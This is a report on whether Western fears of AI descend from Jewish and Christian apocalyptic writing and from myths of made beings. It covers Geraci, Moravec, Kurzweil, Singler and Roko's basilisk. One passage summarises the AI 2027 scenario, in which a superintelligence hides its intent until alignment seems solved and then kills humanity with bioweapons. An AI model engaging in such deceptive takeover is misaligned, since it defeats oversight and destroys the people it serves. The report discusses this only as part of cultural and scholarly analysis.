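# Religious and mythical roots of Western fears about artificial minds

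## What "religious roots" can mean

Many scholars and critics trace Western fear of artificial intelligence (AI) to religion, specifically to Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world and to older legends of artificial creatures that turn on their makers. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compared forecasts of AI disaster with the accounts of the end of the world and found the same sequence of events in both. Thelot concluded that the warnings matter less as a guide to policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

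Other writers reply that the fear of thinking machines is recent and rests on arguments about how such machines would behave, and that its likeness to scripture proves little. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "religious roots" covers several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Both sides also use terms they seldom define.

### Apocalypse in Daniel, 1 Enoch and Revelation

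Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the last things: death, judgement and the end of the world. The narrower word "apocalypse", from the Greek *apokalypsis* ("revelation"), first named a kind of Jewish and Christian writing in which a vision or an angel shows a human seer how God will end the present age. People later used it for any world-ending event. The ancient books offered encouragement to readers suffering hardship or persecution. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, quotes Domenico Agostini, who studies this literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale: "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative."

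The best-known Jewish example is chapter 7 of the Hebrew Bible's Book of Daniel, in which Daniel dreams of four beasts that come up out of the sea. According to the introduction in Posen Library's *Daniel's Dream of the Four Beasts and the Son of Man*, the beasts stand for the Babylonian, Median, Persian and Greek empires, all of which fail and give way to the kingdom of God. The fourth beast grows an arrogant "little horn". Many interpreters take the horn for Antiochus IV, who ruled Syria from 175 to 164 BCE and persecuted the Jews, but the study site Enter the Bible cautions that scholars dispute all such identifications. In the translation published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, God then takes a throne of flames for the judgement, the court convenes over open books, and the beast is killed and burned.

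In Daniel's twelfth chapter, many of the dead awake after a time of unequaled distress, some to everlasting life and others to disgrace, and "those with insight" shine like the stars, that is, like angels. Someone on the bank of a river asks how long this will last. The answer is three and a half years, which the chapter then gives in days, first as 1,290 and then as 1,335. According to a note in USCCB's *Daniel, Chapter 12*, the author most probably calculated the longer figure after the shorter period had passed.

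1 Enoch is a Jewish collection, partly from the same period, that most churches leave out of the Bible. *Selections from 1 Enoch* (Hanneken, 2022) reprints two of its visions in a modern translation. One of them, the Apocalypse of Weeks, divides history into ten "weeks". In the seventh, a "perverse generation" arises, and scholars generally place the author at about this point, shortly before the end. In the eighth, the righteous receive a sword and carry out judgement on the wicked. In the tenth, the watchers, angels who had gone astray, are judged. A new heaven then replaces the old one, and countless weeks follow in which nobody mentions sin again.

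The other vision retells history with animals in place of people. Adam is a white bull, and Israel is a flock of sheep under seventy shepherds. The shepherds kill far more sheep than God has allowed, and a heavenly scribe records every death. God opens the sealed books and condemns the fallen stars, the shepherds and the blinded sheep to an abyss of fire. A larger house then replaces the old one, and finally all the species turn into white cattle, which returns humanity to the form it had in Adam.

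Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, dates from the later first century CE and reuses much of this material. Plagues and deception grow worse under a beast that demands worship. Christ returns, defeats the beast and reigns for a thousand years. After a last revolt, the dead stand before the throne, the books lie open again, and a new heaven and a new earth appear, without death. Millennialism, the expectation of a coming age of peace and perfection on earth, often after a time of disaster, takes its name from the thousand years. Thelot points out that some scholars reserve the word millenarianism for versions in which catastrophe brings about the good age, but this report uses the broader term for both.

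Writers on AI have in mind a story in which the present age is corrupt and judgement is near. Destruction sweeps away the old order, God makes a new world, and its people have transformed bodies. Not every text has every part (Daniel 12 has no new earth, and not all of its dead rise). But in all three books God brings the end, and it is good news for the faithful because the destruction falls on their oppressors.

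### AI catastrophe, the singularity and transhumanism

An AI catastrophe means that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *AI 2027*, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one in the ending that Pinker (2026) retells in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (the forecast has two endings). A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, waits until people believe they have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, it releases biological weapons in the major cities and hunts down the survivors with drones. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker, a psychologist, has been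 sceptical of such scenarios since at least 2018.

People inside the industry hold similar views. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed Coxon. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds above ten percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to today's AI, told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Ball reports both statements in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and argues that the industry has imposed the whole story on public debate. Whatever their merit, these are estimates about a physical event within the lifetime of most people now alive.

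The singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The usual reasoning is that a machine able to design better machines would produce a successor even better at designing them, and that this cycle would keep speeding up. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, described it as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*). He wrote that this future would be as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. The definition doesn't specify whether the outcome would be good or bad.

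Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Their best-known advocate, the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Others hope to upload their minds to computers and leave their bodies behind.

A person can fear AI catastrophe while dismissing transhumanist hopes. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped lead a 2023 call to pause the training of powerful AI, told Fauria that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. Much of the polemic about AI as religion concerns the hopes. For example, Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, attacks people who look forward to uploaded minds and a successor species. Even if the transhumanist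 hope of a new body came from Christianity, it would not follow that the fear of extinction did too.

### Four claims

In September 2026 the Religion Media Centre, a British body that informs journalists about religion, held a debate on AI and the future of humanity. A headline in *Religion news 25 September 2026* (Peacock, 2026) described resistance to the acceleration of AI as "linked to religious ideas of the apocalypse". "Linked" could mean any of four things: the fear and the religious idea have the same shape (resemblance); the religious idea reached the people who formed the modern one (transmission); a religious heritage makes AI catastrophe believable or gripping to people (appeal); or the fear's origin makes it less likely to be true (discredit).

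The idea of progress, the belief that history carries humanity toward a better condition, shows how these come apart. It resembles the Christian story of history moving toward God's kingdom, yet its eighteenth-century champions could have drawn it wholly from the success of the sciences, and a Christian upbringing could still have made their readers quick to believe it. Had they drawn it from sermons instead, readers without that upbringing might have believed it just as readily, and figures on health and wages would still decide whether life was getting better. (Where the idea did come from is a question on which philosophers have long disagreed.)

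Resemblance is the easiest of the four to assert and the hardest to measure. Thelot uses six stages, each with an AI version: a soiled state of the world (the flawed human body), a prophecy (the promise of superintelligence), a tribulation (mass unemployment), a threat to human survival (a misaligned machine), rescue by a higher power (the researcher who solves alignment), and utopia (digital immortality). The match is striking, but the six beliefs don't all come from the same people. The flawed body and digital immortality come from transhumanists, while the misaligned machine comes from people who expect it to kill everyone. *AI 2027* ends with no judge and no new world for the righteous.

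The role given to superintelligence also varies. Thelot compares it to the Antichrist, the deceiver of the last days. Beth Singler, a scholar of digital religion at the University of Zurich, took part in the September debate and compared the singularity with the rapture, the belief of many American evangelicals that Christ will suddenly take believers up to heaven before the last disasters. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), superintelligence stands in for God in her comparison. The two comparisons need not conflict, since Thelot is matching a fear and Singler a hope, but they show how much freedom the method allows. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. So the outline also fits a warning about an asteroid, which astronomers can worry about without drawing on religion. A good test of resemblance would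 fix the list of features in advance, count misfits as well as matches, and apply the same list to warnings of nuclear war or pandemics. If those warnings match as well as AI warnings do, the resemblance is common to disaster warnings in general.

Transmission is a historical claim, so it requires evidence of how an idea was passed on. That evidence is what the founders of the field read, what they learned as children, which novels and films exposed them to the theme, and whether the dates run in the right order. The dates alone can disprove a theory. For example, if the golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend, became dangerous only late in its history, then earlier golem stories cannot have taught anyone to fear it. Robert Geraci, whose *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) is the best-known case for religious descent, therefore relies on more than likeness.

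Religious wording is weaker evidence of religious roots than it looks. The *Terminator* films call the day of the machines' attack Judgment Day, and Singler has written about that religious language, but a screenwriter can take a name from scripture and the plot from somewhere else. It also doesn't prove much when someone who fears AI cites an old story. Tegmark told Fauria that religious texts and Greek myths are full of people who play god and come to a bad end. He plainly knows the stories, but only a biography or a dated document could show whether his worry came from them or he was already worried and found them useful.

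Claims about appeal concern the audience. They could be true even if every engineer who shaped the idea of AI catastrophe had grown up without the Bible, because the public that received the idea had grown up with it. Surveys across countries and faiths could provide evidence if they control for wealth and experience of AI. So could experiments that describe the same danger in religious and in plain language and compare how alarmed people are. Such a claim is testable only if it is about a particular heritage. Rensin (2026), in *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, argues that people at every stage of civilization have longed for a higher mind to judge and destroy them, which would predict much the same fear in Seoul as in Dallas.

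Discredit is a different kind of claim because it concerns what people ought to believe about machines. It depends on transmission or appeal, since an idea that merely looks religious has no religious origin to count against it. It also assumes that people would issue these warnings whether or not the danger was real. Failed prophecies might partly support that assumption. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, and Daniel's two sums show how a believer can respond when a predicted date passes. But these failures count against AI forecasts only if the same habits of mind produced the forecasts, and technical arguments or experiments that hold up on their own would count in the forecasts' favor. Even if the argument for discredit fully succeeded, it would only remove the warnings as evidence, and whether the danger is real would remain an open question.

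Thelot's essay treats the resemblance between fears of AI and religious fears as enough to discredit the fears of AI, but the speakers at the September debate did not. According to The Korea Daily, Singler focused on how people describe the risks of AI and set aside whether AI is dangerous. Steven Croft, the former Bishop of Oxford, argued that the risks deserve far more serious attention even if the language around them echoes religious prophecies of doom.

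## The view that AI prophecy repeats Jewish and Christian apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, was studying robotics when he noticed how often engineers wrote about immortality, resurrection and salvation, according to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, which interviewed him. Geraci, then at Manhattan College in New York, concluded that these writers had kept the structure of ancient apocalypse but replaced God with evolution and computers. He called their forecasts "Apocalyptic AI".

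### Geraci's four features

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses share with popular books on robotics: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. His 2010 book of the same main title added dualism, the view that the world is divided between two opposed sides. According to Geraci and Robinson (2019) in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, believers in the modern version see a universe split between mind and body. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious world of computation to solve this and plan to enter it by uploading their minds to machines.

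The features depend on one another. Dualism alone needn't make anyone long for the end of the world, since a dualist could believe that good is winning, as Geraci points out in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*. Someone who feels that the wrong side is in charge wants the whole world replaced. And since people's present bodies belong to the old world, they need different bodies for the new one. Geraci finds all of these steps in the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and a shared chain of reasoning is harder to attribute to chance than a shared image.

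### What Moravec and Kurzweil forecast

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He began by estimating the brain's computing power. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) estimated that the retina sends the brain a million results ten times a second, and that a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each one. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to cover the whole brain and got 10 trillion. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

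Moravec next described how a person might join the machines. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and feels no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. His speculation ended with a civilization that spreads outward from the sun and might turn the universe into "an extended thinking entity".

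Kurzweil brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the 2005 book, he argues that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He calculates that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its early years. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a final epoch in which the universe "wakes up".

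None of this reasoning depends on God, and engineers can dispute it on technical grounds. Geraci bases his case on what the two authors hope to get from the machines.

### Dualism and alienation

In Fourth Ezra, a Jewish apocalypse from around 100 CE, an angel says that the Most High "has made not one world but two". The present world is narrow and full of toil, and the righteous must pass through it to reach the better one.

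Moravec's dualism separates mind from matter, and he used the religious vocabulary himself. He published the essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* in 1986, and elsewhere he located the soul "in the abstract relationships represented" rather than in the machinery that represents them. On this view, a person is a pattern that the body merely carries. Kurzweil makes the same division in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he writes that people don't always need real bodies and that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

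As an example of apocalyptic alienation, Geraci quotes the complaint of the righteous in 1 Enoch, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail". They say they worked hard and sinners took the proceeds. Moravec and Kurzweil complain instead about biology. Moravec writes of an "uneasy truce between mind and body" that collapses at death, when "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". Kurzweil describes our "version 1.0" bodies as frail and tiresome to maintain. He also writes that the brain's basic operations are millions of times slower than a circuit's, and that much human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed". A passage in the seventh chapter of Fourth Ezra is closer to their complaint than the one from 1 Enoch. In it, Ezra laments that the mind comes from dust like everything else, so that "we are tormented, because we perish and we know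 it".

Still, Ezra complains more that the wicked rule and God seems to allow it. Ancient apocalyptic dualism is moral, and Geraci acknowledges that most of its believers objected to the bodies of sinful humanity, not to bodies as such. Moravec considers flesh a poor material however its owner behaves. His attitude is closer to that of the Gnostics, religious groups of the early centuries CE, many of whom regarded the material world as a prison for the spirit. In *AI*, the theologian Michael Horton (2026) therefore classes the movement as neo-Gnostic and accuses it of twisting the Christian story of creation, fall and redemption. If Horton is right, the forecasts still have religious roots, but in a tradition that the early church fought.

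### The new world and its bodies

AI prophecy most closely resembles Jewish and Christian apocalypse in its vision of a new world. Geraci traces Revelation's new heaven and new earth to Isaiah, where he reads them as a metaphor, and notes that only the later apocalypses meant them literally. Kurzweil also means his version literally. In his sixth epoch, the "dumb" matter of the universe becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* gives the universe's capacity as about 10^90 calculations per second. Moravec's *Robot* describes a "Mind Fire" that burns across the cosmos and leaves behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". The dualism ends because matter has turned into mind, a point Kurzweil also makes when he predicts that no distinction will remain between physical and virtual reality.

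Revelation describes a thousand-year reign followed by a final new creation. Geraci also sees these two stages in the expectation that technology will first make a paradise on earth and then sweep biological life away. Moravec, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, does promise people a "comfortable retirement" before the robots leave for space. But Geraci and Robinson's claim of "obvious influence" here seems too strong, because any forecaster who expects machines to improve gradually will predict that the machines will serve people for a time before they no longer need them.

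The apostle Paul describes the purified body when he tells the Corinthians that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God", and so the dead will rise imperishable and the living will be changed. Moravec gives engineering reasons for a similar conclusion: protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, radiation damages it, and neurons are slow. Even a genetically improved human, he writes, would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". His surgical patient wakes in a "shiny new body of the style, color, and material of your choice", thinks at the old speed at first, and then turns a control from "slow" to "fast". This order of events is oddly close to that in 2 Baruch, another Jewish apocalypse from about the same time as Fourth Ezra. There the dead first return in exactly their old form, so that the living can recognize them, and only then take on the splendor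 of angels.

Both authors promise a resurrection of the dead. They hold that a person's identity is a pattern, so an accurate enough simulation of a person would be that person. According to The New Atlantis, which draws on a book by Ed Regis, Moravec thought a powerful enough supercomputer could bring back Isaac Newton from whatever information about him survived.

But Moravec (1992) later predicted, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, that uploaded people would discard their simulated bodies. They would compete badly with artificial minds, like a deep-sea diver among dolphins, and to keep up they would give up first the body and then, piece by piece, their human ways of thinking. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human", whereas Paul's risen Christians remain themselves. Moravec's future also has nobody who decides who deserves to enter it. The nearest thing to a judgement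 is his prediction that antisocial software "would sell poorly", so manufacturers would stop making it.

Kurzweil's version is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. Geraci's theory therefore fits these books well but not perfectly. Their new world is the closest match to Jewish and Christian apocalypse, while their dualism is between mind and matter rather than good and evil.

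### An older religion of technology

Geraci (2010) argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that AI prophecy descends from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition as well as resembling it. He concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from a study of ancient Christianity, but says the desire for it clearly arises from that tradition. Nearly all the writers he studies reject the God of the Bible, but in his account they still use the Bible's themes of salvation, which lend their books authority. Kurzweil calls the work a "spiritual quest" and has written of the need for a new religion.

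Some nineteen centuries separate Revelation from AI research at Carnegie Mellon, but the historian David Noble had already proposed a link in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). Noble argued that early Christians saw no connection between practical crafts and salvation, and that this changed in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena taught that the crafts belonged to humanity's original, godlike endowment. In Noble's account, medieval monks could then treat invention as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost, and from the twelfth century onward millennial thinkers took this recovery as a sign that the end was approaching. Noble followed the idea through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI. Geraci cites him for the point that the religious aims of Western technology were once open and have only recently been camouflaged.

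Noble's history shows that Christians attached hopes of salvation to machines long before computers, which makes transmission plausible. It doesn't establish that Moravec got his ideas that way, and it is disputed whether such extensive similarities are enough to show descent. Noble's history is also about hope throughout, from Adam's perfection to the Mind Fire.

Geraci has better evidence that the ideas spread than that they came from Jewish and Christian apocalypse. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. In June 2008 the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, with a circulation above 385,000, devoted a special report to the singularity, though most of its contributors thought the event very distant or impossible. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first graduate program at Singularity University,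 which Kurzweil helped to found. But many people Geraci met at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He thinks a society's religious environment affects how the public receives robots, and offers Japan as a contrast.

### Kurzweil beside Hal Lindsey

In 2012, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared AI prophecy with the work of Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, Christian authors popular with American readers, rather than with ancient books. He estimated that their combined sales might exceed 100 million. His comparison avoids one weakness in Geraci's case, because an engineer who had never read 1 Enoch could easily have absorbed Lindsey's ideas from the surrounding culture.

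In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which he wrote with Carole Carlson, Lindsey reads the Bible as a timetable. The sequence begins with the founding of Israel in 1948, and the rest should follow within about forty years. Christ takes believers into the sky and gives them bodies that don't age. Seven years of tribulation follow, then the thousand-year reign, a last revolt and a new creation, in which Christ pulls apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them.

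Cole-Turner found that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect great changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Both also expect the physical universe to change. Kurzweil even discusses a counterpart to the rapture, John Smart's idea of "transcension", in which a civilization fills its region of space with intelligence, creates a new universe and leaves this one. He raises it because no one has seen signs of other civilizations in the sky.

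Lindsey believes that only God can rescue anyone and that technology only makes human wickedness more destructive, whereas Kurzweil expects technology to bring about the rescue. Cole-Turner warns against overstating this contrast, since in Kurzweil's story superhuman intelligence soon takes over from people. Kurzweil's godlike intelligence also differs from Lindsey's God in that the universe produces it and it appears at the end, while Lindsey's God is there from the beginning.

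Kurzweil is closer in mood to the other two, Warren and Bell, who share his confidence that things will turn out well. Warren, who wrote *The Purpose Driven Life*, calls it futile to speculate about the date of the ending. Bell expects heaven to arrive on this earth, with human beings as God's partners in the work, and in *Love Wins* he questions whether a loving God would send billions of people to hell. But Warren insists that people will never become gods, and he and Bell want to improve character, while Kurzweil wants to improve the hardware. Cole-Turner did not settle on an explanation for the similarities. Centuries of Christianity may have produced a culture of "perpetual discontent and expectation", or the technologists may be inventing a religion of their own, which would share some features with the one it is meant to replace.

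Cole-Turner also noticed that Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 talk made the term "singularity" famous, was less cheerful than other writers on the subject. Vinge warned that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Cole-Turner thought him the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey, because both describe people caught up in the actions of greater powers that may not wish them well.

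### From salvation to extinction

Geraci's theory doesn't fully account for warnings like Vinge's. The writers Geraci studies promise immortality, and Kurzweil still does. His publisher describes *The Singularity Is Nearer* as "fundamentally optimistic". But the people who now warn of AI catastrophe expect everyone to die. Geraci holds that apocalyptic believers are fundamentally optimistic, and he calls Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films "eschatological" because they show the end of the old times without the start of new ones. By his own definitions, the ending of *AI 2027* in which machines kill everyone isn't an apocalypse.

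Rereading Moravec is one way to close the gap, because human extinction is already part of his good news. In *Mind Children* he expected cultural change to sweep humanity away and its artificial offspring to take its place. In his synopsis of *Robot* he says that robots could "rather quickly" displace people from existence, and that this alarms him less than it does many others. The robots would be humanity's "mind children", built "in our image and likeness", and parents should "bow out" when they can no longer contribute. "Tame" superintelligences might look after people for a while, but the future belongs to the "wild" ones. Even uploading began partly as a defense, since Moravec's 1986 essay presents it as his solution to "the annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area.

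A pessimist can accept most of Moravec's forecast and reject his attitude to it. If the machines are not our children in any sense that matters, and if uploading fails or nobody offers it, then humans will simply have built their replacement. Novelists saw the possibilities early. Geraci mentions Charles Stross, whose domineering machines use uploaded human minds as currency. The science writer Adam Becker goes further and argues that prophets of doom and prophets of paradise serve the same interests. Religion News Service reports that Becker includes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in this charge. Becker may be right that both groups share a picture of superintelligence, but people who want to protect others from it do not worship it just because they share that picture.

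### Singler on hope and despair

Beth Singler has done the most to extend the theory to fear of AI. She proposed an "anthropology of anxiety", which records what people fear, what forms the fear takes and which parts of their culture shape it. In research she presented in 2018, she compared a group that looked forward to AI with one that dreaded it, and argued that anxiety underlay both attitudes.

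The hopeful group was a philosophical society that met for two days at a British university. Attendance peaked at fifty or sixty people, mostly young white men. One speaker told them they had an ethical duty to phase out suffering, if necessary by redesigning human beings, and others treated the earth as disposable. To Singler, this sounded like the old promise of a perfect world and glorified bodies. When she suggested in a discussion group that the society's search for an ultimate ground of "the good" was rather like talk about God, the members strongly denied it.

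She looked for examples of despair on the internet. After the company Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot leaping over obstacles in October 2018, people on Twitter joked and fretted about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. She found a more philosophical dread on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded to refine "the art of human rationality". In its 2016 survey, 84.2 percent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9 percent came from families without religion. Most respondents had therefore left their family's faith. This fits the idea that religious patterns outlive belief, but a survey of young atheists in a mostly Christian country would find the same thing on a forum about almost any subject.

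Her central example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the LessWrong user Roko posted in 2010. Roko imagined a superintelligence built to end suffering. Any delay in building it would mean more suffering, so it would want people in the past to have hurried. It couldn't change the past, but it could adopt a policy of punishing everyone who had known it was possible and had not worked to create it. Anyone who foresaw this policy would have a reason to help build it now. (Decision theorists call such influence "acausal" because it depends on one party predicting another, not on cause and effect.) Dying would be no escape, because the machine could simulate the dead and torment the copies forever. People who had never heard the argument would be safe, which is why it is compared to the basilisk, a mythical creature that turned those who saw it to stone.

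Yudkowsky shut down the discussion and banned the topic, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. The ban helped make the idea famous. Some members said they had met the same idea in Sunday school. Others compared it to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that believing in God is prudent because the stakes are infinite. The parallel with hell is close. Both involve a judge who knows what each person did, a resurrection and an eternal punishment. Even the exemption for the ignorant has a precedent in Christian arguments about people who never heard the gospel.

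But the basilisk is weak evidence about the wider fear. Nobody counted the distressed readers, and Yudkowsky hoped the argument was false. The argument also has an obvious flaw, because once the machine exists, it gains nothing by torturing people for past laziness unless it has somehow committed itself to doing so. More importantly, Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton fear that AI will kill people, not that it will bring them back to torture them.

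Singler also explains the dread without relying much on scripture. The anthropologist Mary Douglas described dirt as "matter out of place", and Singler suggests that AI disturbs people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect one. If this is the source of the dread, people who have never heard of Revelation should feel it too, and apocalyptic language would be a way of expressing it.

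Her later work looks beyond hidden apocalyptic themes. *Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), her introduction to the subject, also covers how existing religions reject, adopt or adapt to AI and how new religious movements form around it. She avoids ruling on which of these are genuine. When someone at a Christian festival in 2024 asked whether AI would lead to "fake religions", she questioned the word "fake". Geraci is more willing to judge, and borrows the phrase "authentic fake" for transhumanism, meaning that it serves the real functions of a religion by fraudulent means.

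### An apocalypse without a redeemed world

The fear of extinction, taken alone, fits the four features fairly poorly. Its dualism is faint, since the usual warning concerns a machine that pursues the wrong goal and need not be evil. People who campaign to stop superintelligence show the opposite of alienation, because they want to keep the present world, flaws included, whereas Daniel and 1 Enoch express the hope that God will replace it. A new world may arise, but only machines will live in it, and there are no purified bodies.

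The comparison fits better for people who hold both the fear and the hope. Yudkowsky's research institute was once called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it aimed for "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that shares human values and could give people a wonderful future. People with that outlook expect superintelligence to lead to either paradise or destruction, much as the last judgement does. But a misaligned AI would kill its critics along with its builders, without separating the righteous from the wicked as the last judgement does.

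Another difference is that prophecy, as Singler herself observes, usually comes with a call to act, either to bring about the predicted future or to prevent it, whereas in the ancient apocalypses the outcome is fixed and the faithful can only endure until it arrives. Moravec, who considered intelligent machines a "near-term inevitability", is apocalyptic in this sense. The call to prevent disaster belongs to an older kind of biblical writing, the prophetic warning, which Geraci distinguishes from apocalypse proper. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people change their ways, and the city survives. Those who want governments to halt the training of more powerful AI similarly hope that people will heed the warning and avert the disaster.

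## The view that old tales of made beings taught the fear

A creature that people build and cannot control is central to the fear of AI catastrophe. Neither Daniel nor Revelation contains one, and some writers look for the fear's source in other stories. They hold that people in the West expect artificial minds to revolt because storytellers have for centuries described revolts by made beings, meaning artificial creatures of clay, metal, flesh or code. Ed Finn, who directs a center for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, has applied this idea to policy. The political science site Good Authority quotes him as calling killer-robot stories a dangerous way to think about AI, because "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make".

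The tales contain at least three warnings, though commentators often treat them as one. Some tales are about people who usurp God's place by making life. Others are about a servant that follows its master's words so literally that it ruins what the master wanted. In a third group, a slave comes to resent its master and rebels. Only the warning about usurping God is theological. A programmer with no religion can worry about literal obedience, and slaveholders had reason to fear a revolt whatever they believed about God. So even if the tales did teach the fear, its roots might not be religious.

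### Talos and Pandora

In *Gods and Robots*, Mayor (2019) argues that the Greeks were already using imaginary machines to think about free will, slavery and the origins of evil. One was Talos, a bronze giant that Hephaestus, the god of invention, made to guard Crete. Mayor told Stanford News (2019) that Talos marched around the island three times a day and threw boulders at approaching ships. A tube from his head to his foot held ichor, the life fluid of the gods. In the *Argonautica*, a poem of the third century BCE, the sorceress Medea removes a bolt at his ankle and the ichor drains out. Talos never disobeys anyone, but fails because an enemy finds his weak point. Science News' *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity* reports Mayor's caution that modern algorithms have weak points too.

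Hephaestus also made Pandora, on orders from Zeus, who wanted to punish humanity after Prometheus stole fire for it. In Hesiod's original, she is an artificial woman whom the gods made evil on purpose. In later versions she is an innocent woman who opens a box without knowing what is inside. Mayor reads her as a warning about life that is "made, not born". But no human made Pandora, and she does what Zeus intended. The myth is close to the theological warning because Zeus punishes people for taking something that belonged to the gods, but he punishes them for taking fire, not for making an artificial being.

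Other made beings in Greek stories cause no trouble. In Homer, Hephaestus has a staff of Golden Maidens with minds and all the knowledge of the gods, and they simply help him, according to Mayor's outline of the book in Rorotoko, *Gods and Robots* (2019). Aristotle mentioned Hephaestus's self-moving devices when discussing slavery, and remarked that masters would need no slaves if tools could do their own work. The link between artificial servants and slaves is therefore very old, but Aristotle doesn't suggest that the tools might rebel.

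### The brazen heads

Medieval writers told of brass or bronze heads that could answer questions. The English monk William of Malmesbury recorded the first known legend of this kind in about 1125. It concerns Gerbert of Aurillac, a scholar who became Pope Sylvester II. In the passage that Strange History (2018) reprints, Gerbert casts the head of a statue "by a certain inspection of the stars". The head speaks only when spoken to and always truthfully answers yes or no. When Gerbert asks whether he will be pope, it says yes. William adds that Gerbert also asks whether he will die before he sings mass in Jerusalem. The head says no, so Gerbert feels safe until he falls fatally ill after saying mass in a church in Rome known as Jerusalem.

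The newsletter Tedium (2022) describes these legends as cautionary tales about magicians who come to ruin. The makers were usually real scholars whom legend had turned into sorcerers, among them Robert Grosseteste, Albertus Magnus and Roger Bacon. Strange History (2014) estimates that well over three quarters of the legends mention the stars. In *Medieval Robots*, the historian Truitt shows that people attributed such devices to craftsmanship, cosmic forces or demons. Many of the real devices had reached Europe from the East, including a water clock that the caliph of Baghdad sent to Charlemagne (Medieval News, 2009).

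The suspicion of demons was a religious worry about where the head got its knowledge, since a Christian who heard a statue foretell the future had to ask who was speaking. That differs from the fear that a made being will turn on its maker, and sometimes it had more to do with the maker's church than with the head. Mental Floss' *Brazen Heads* describes Robert Greene's Elizabethan play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay* as Protestant propaganda that portrays Catholics as superstitious dabblers in magic. In the play, Bacon loses the head because he falls asleep and his servant fails to wake him when it speaks.

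### The broom and Frankenstein's creature

In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice left alone uses his master's spell to make a broom fetch water. He forgets the word that stops it, and the house floods. He splits the broom with an axe, but then both halves fetch water. The sorcerer comes home and stops them with a few words. A commentary from Aberystwyth University groups the ballad with the legend of the golem of Prague, because in both the creation has no will of its own and people bring it back under control.

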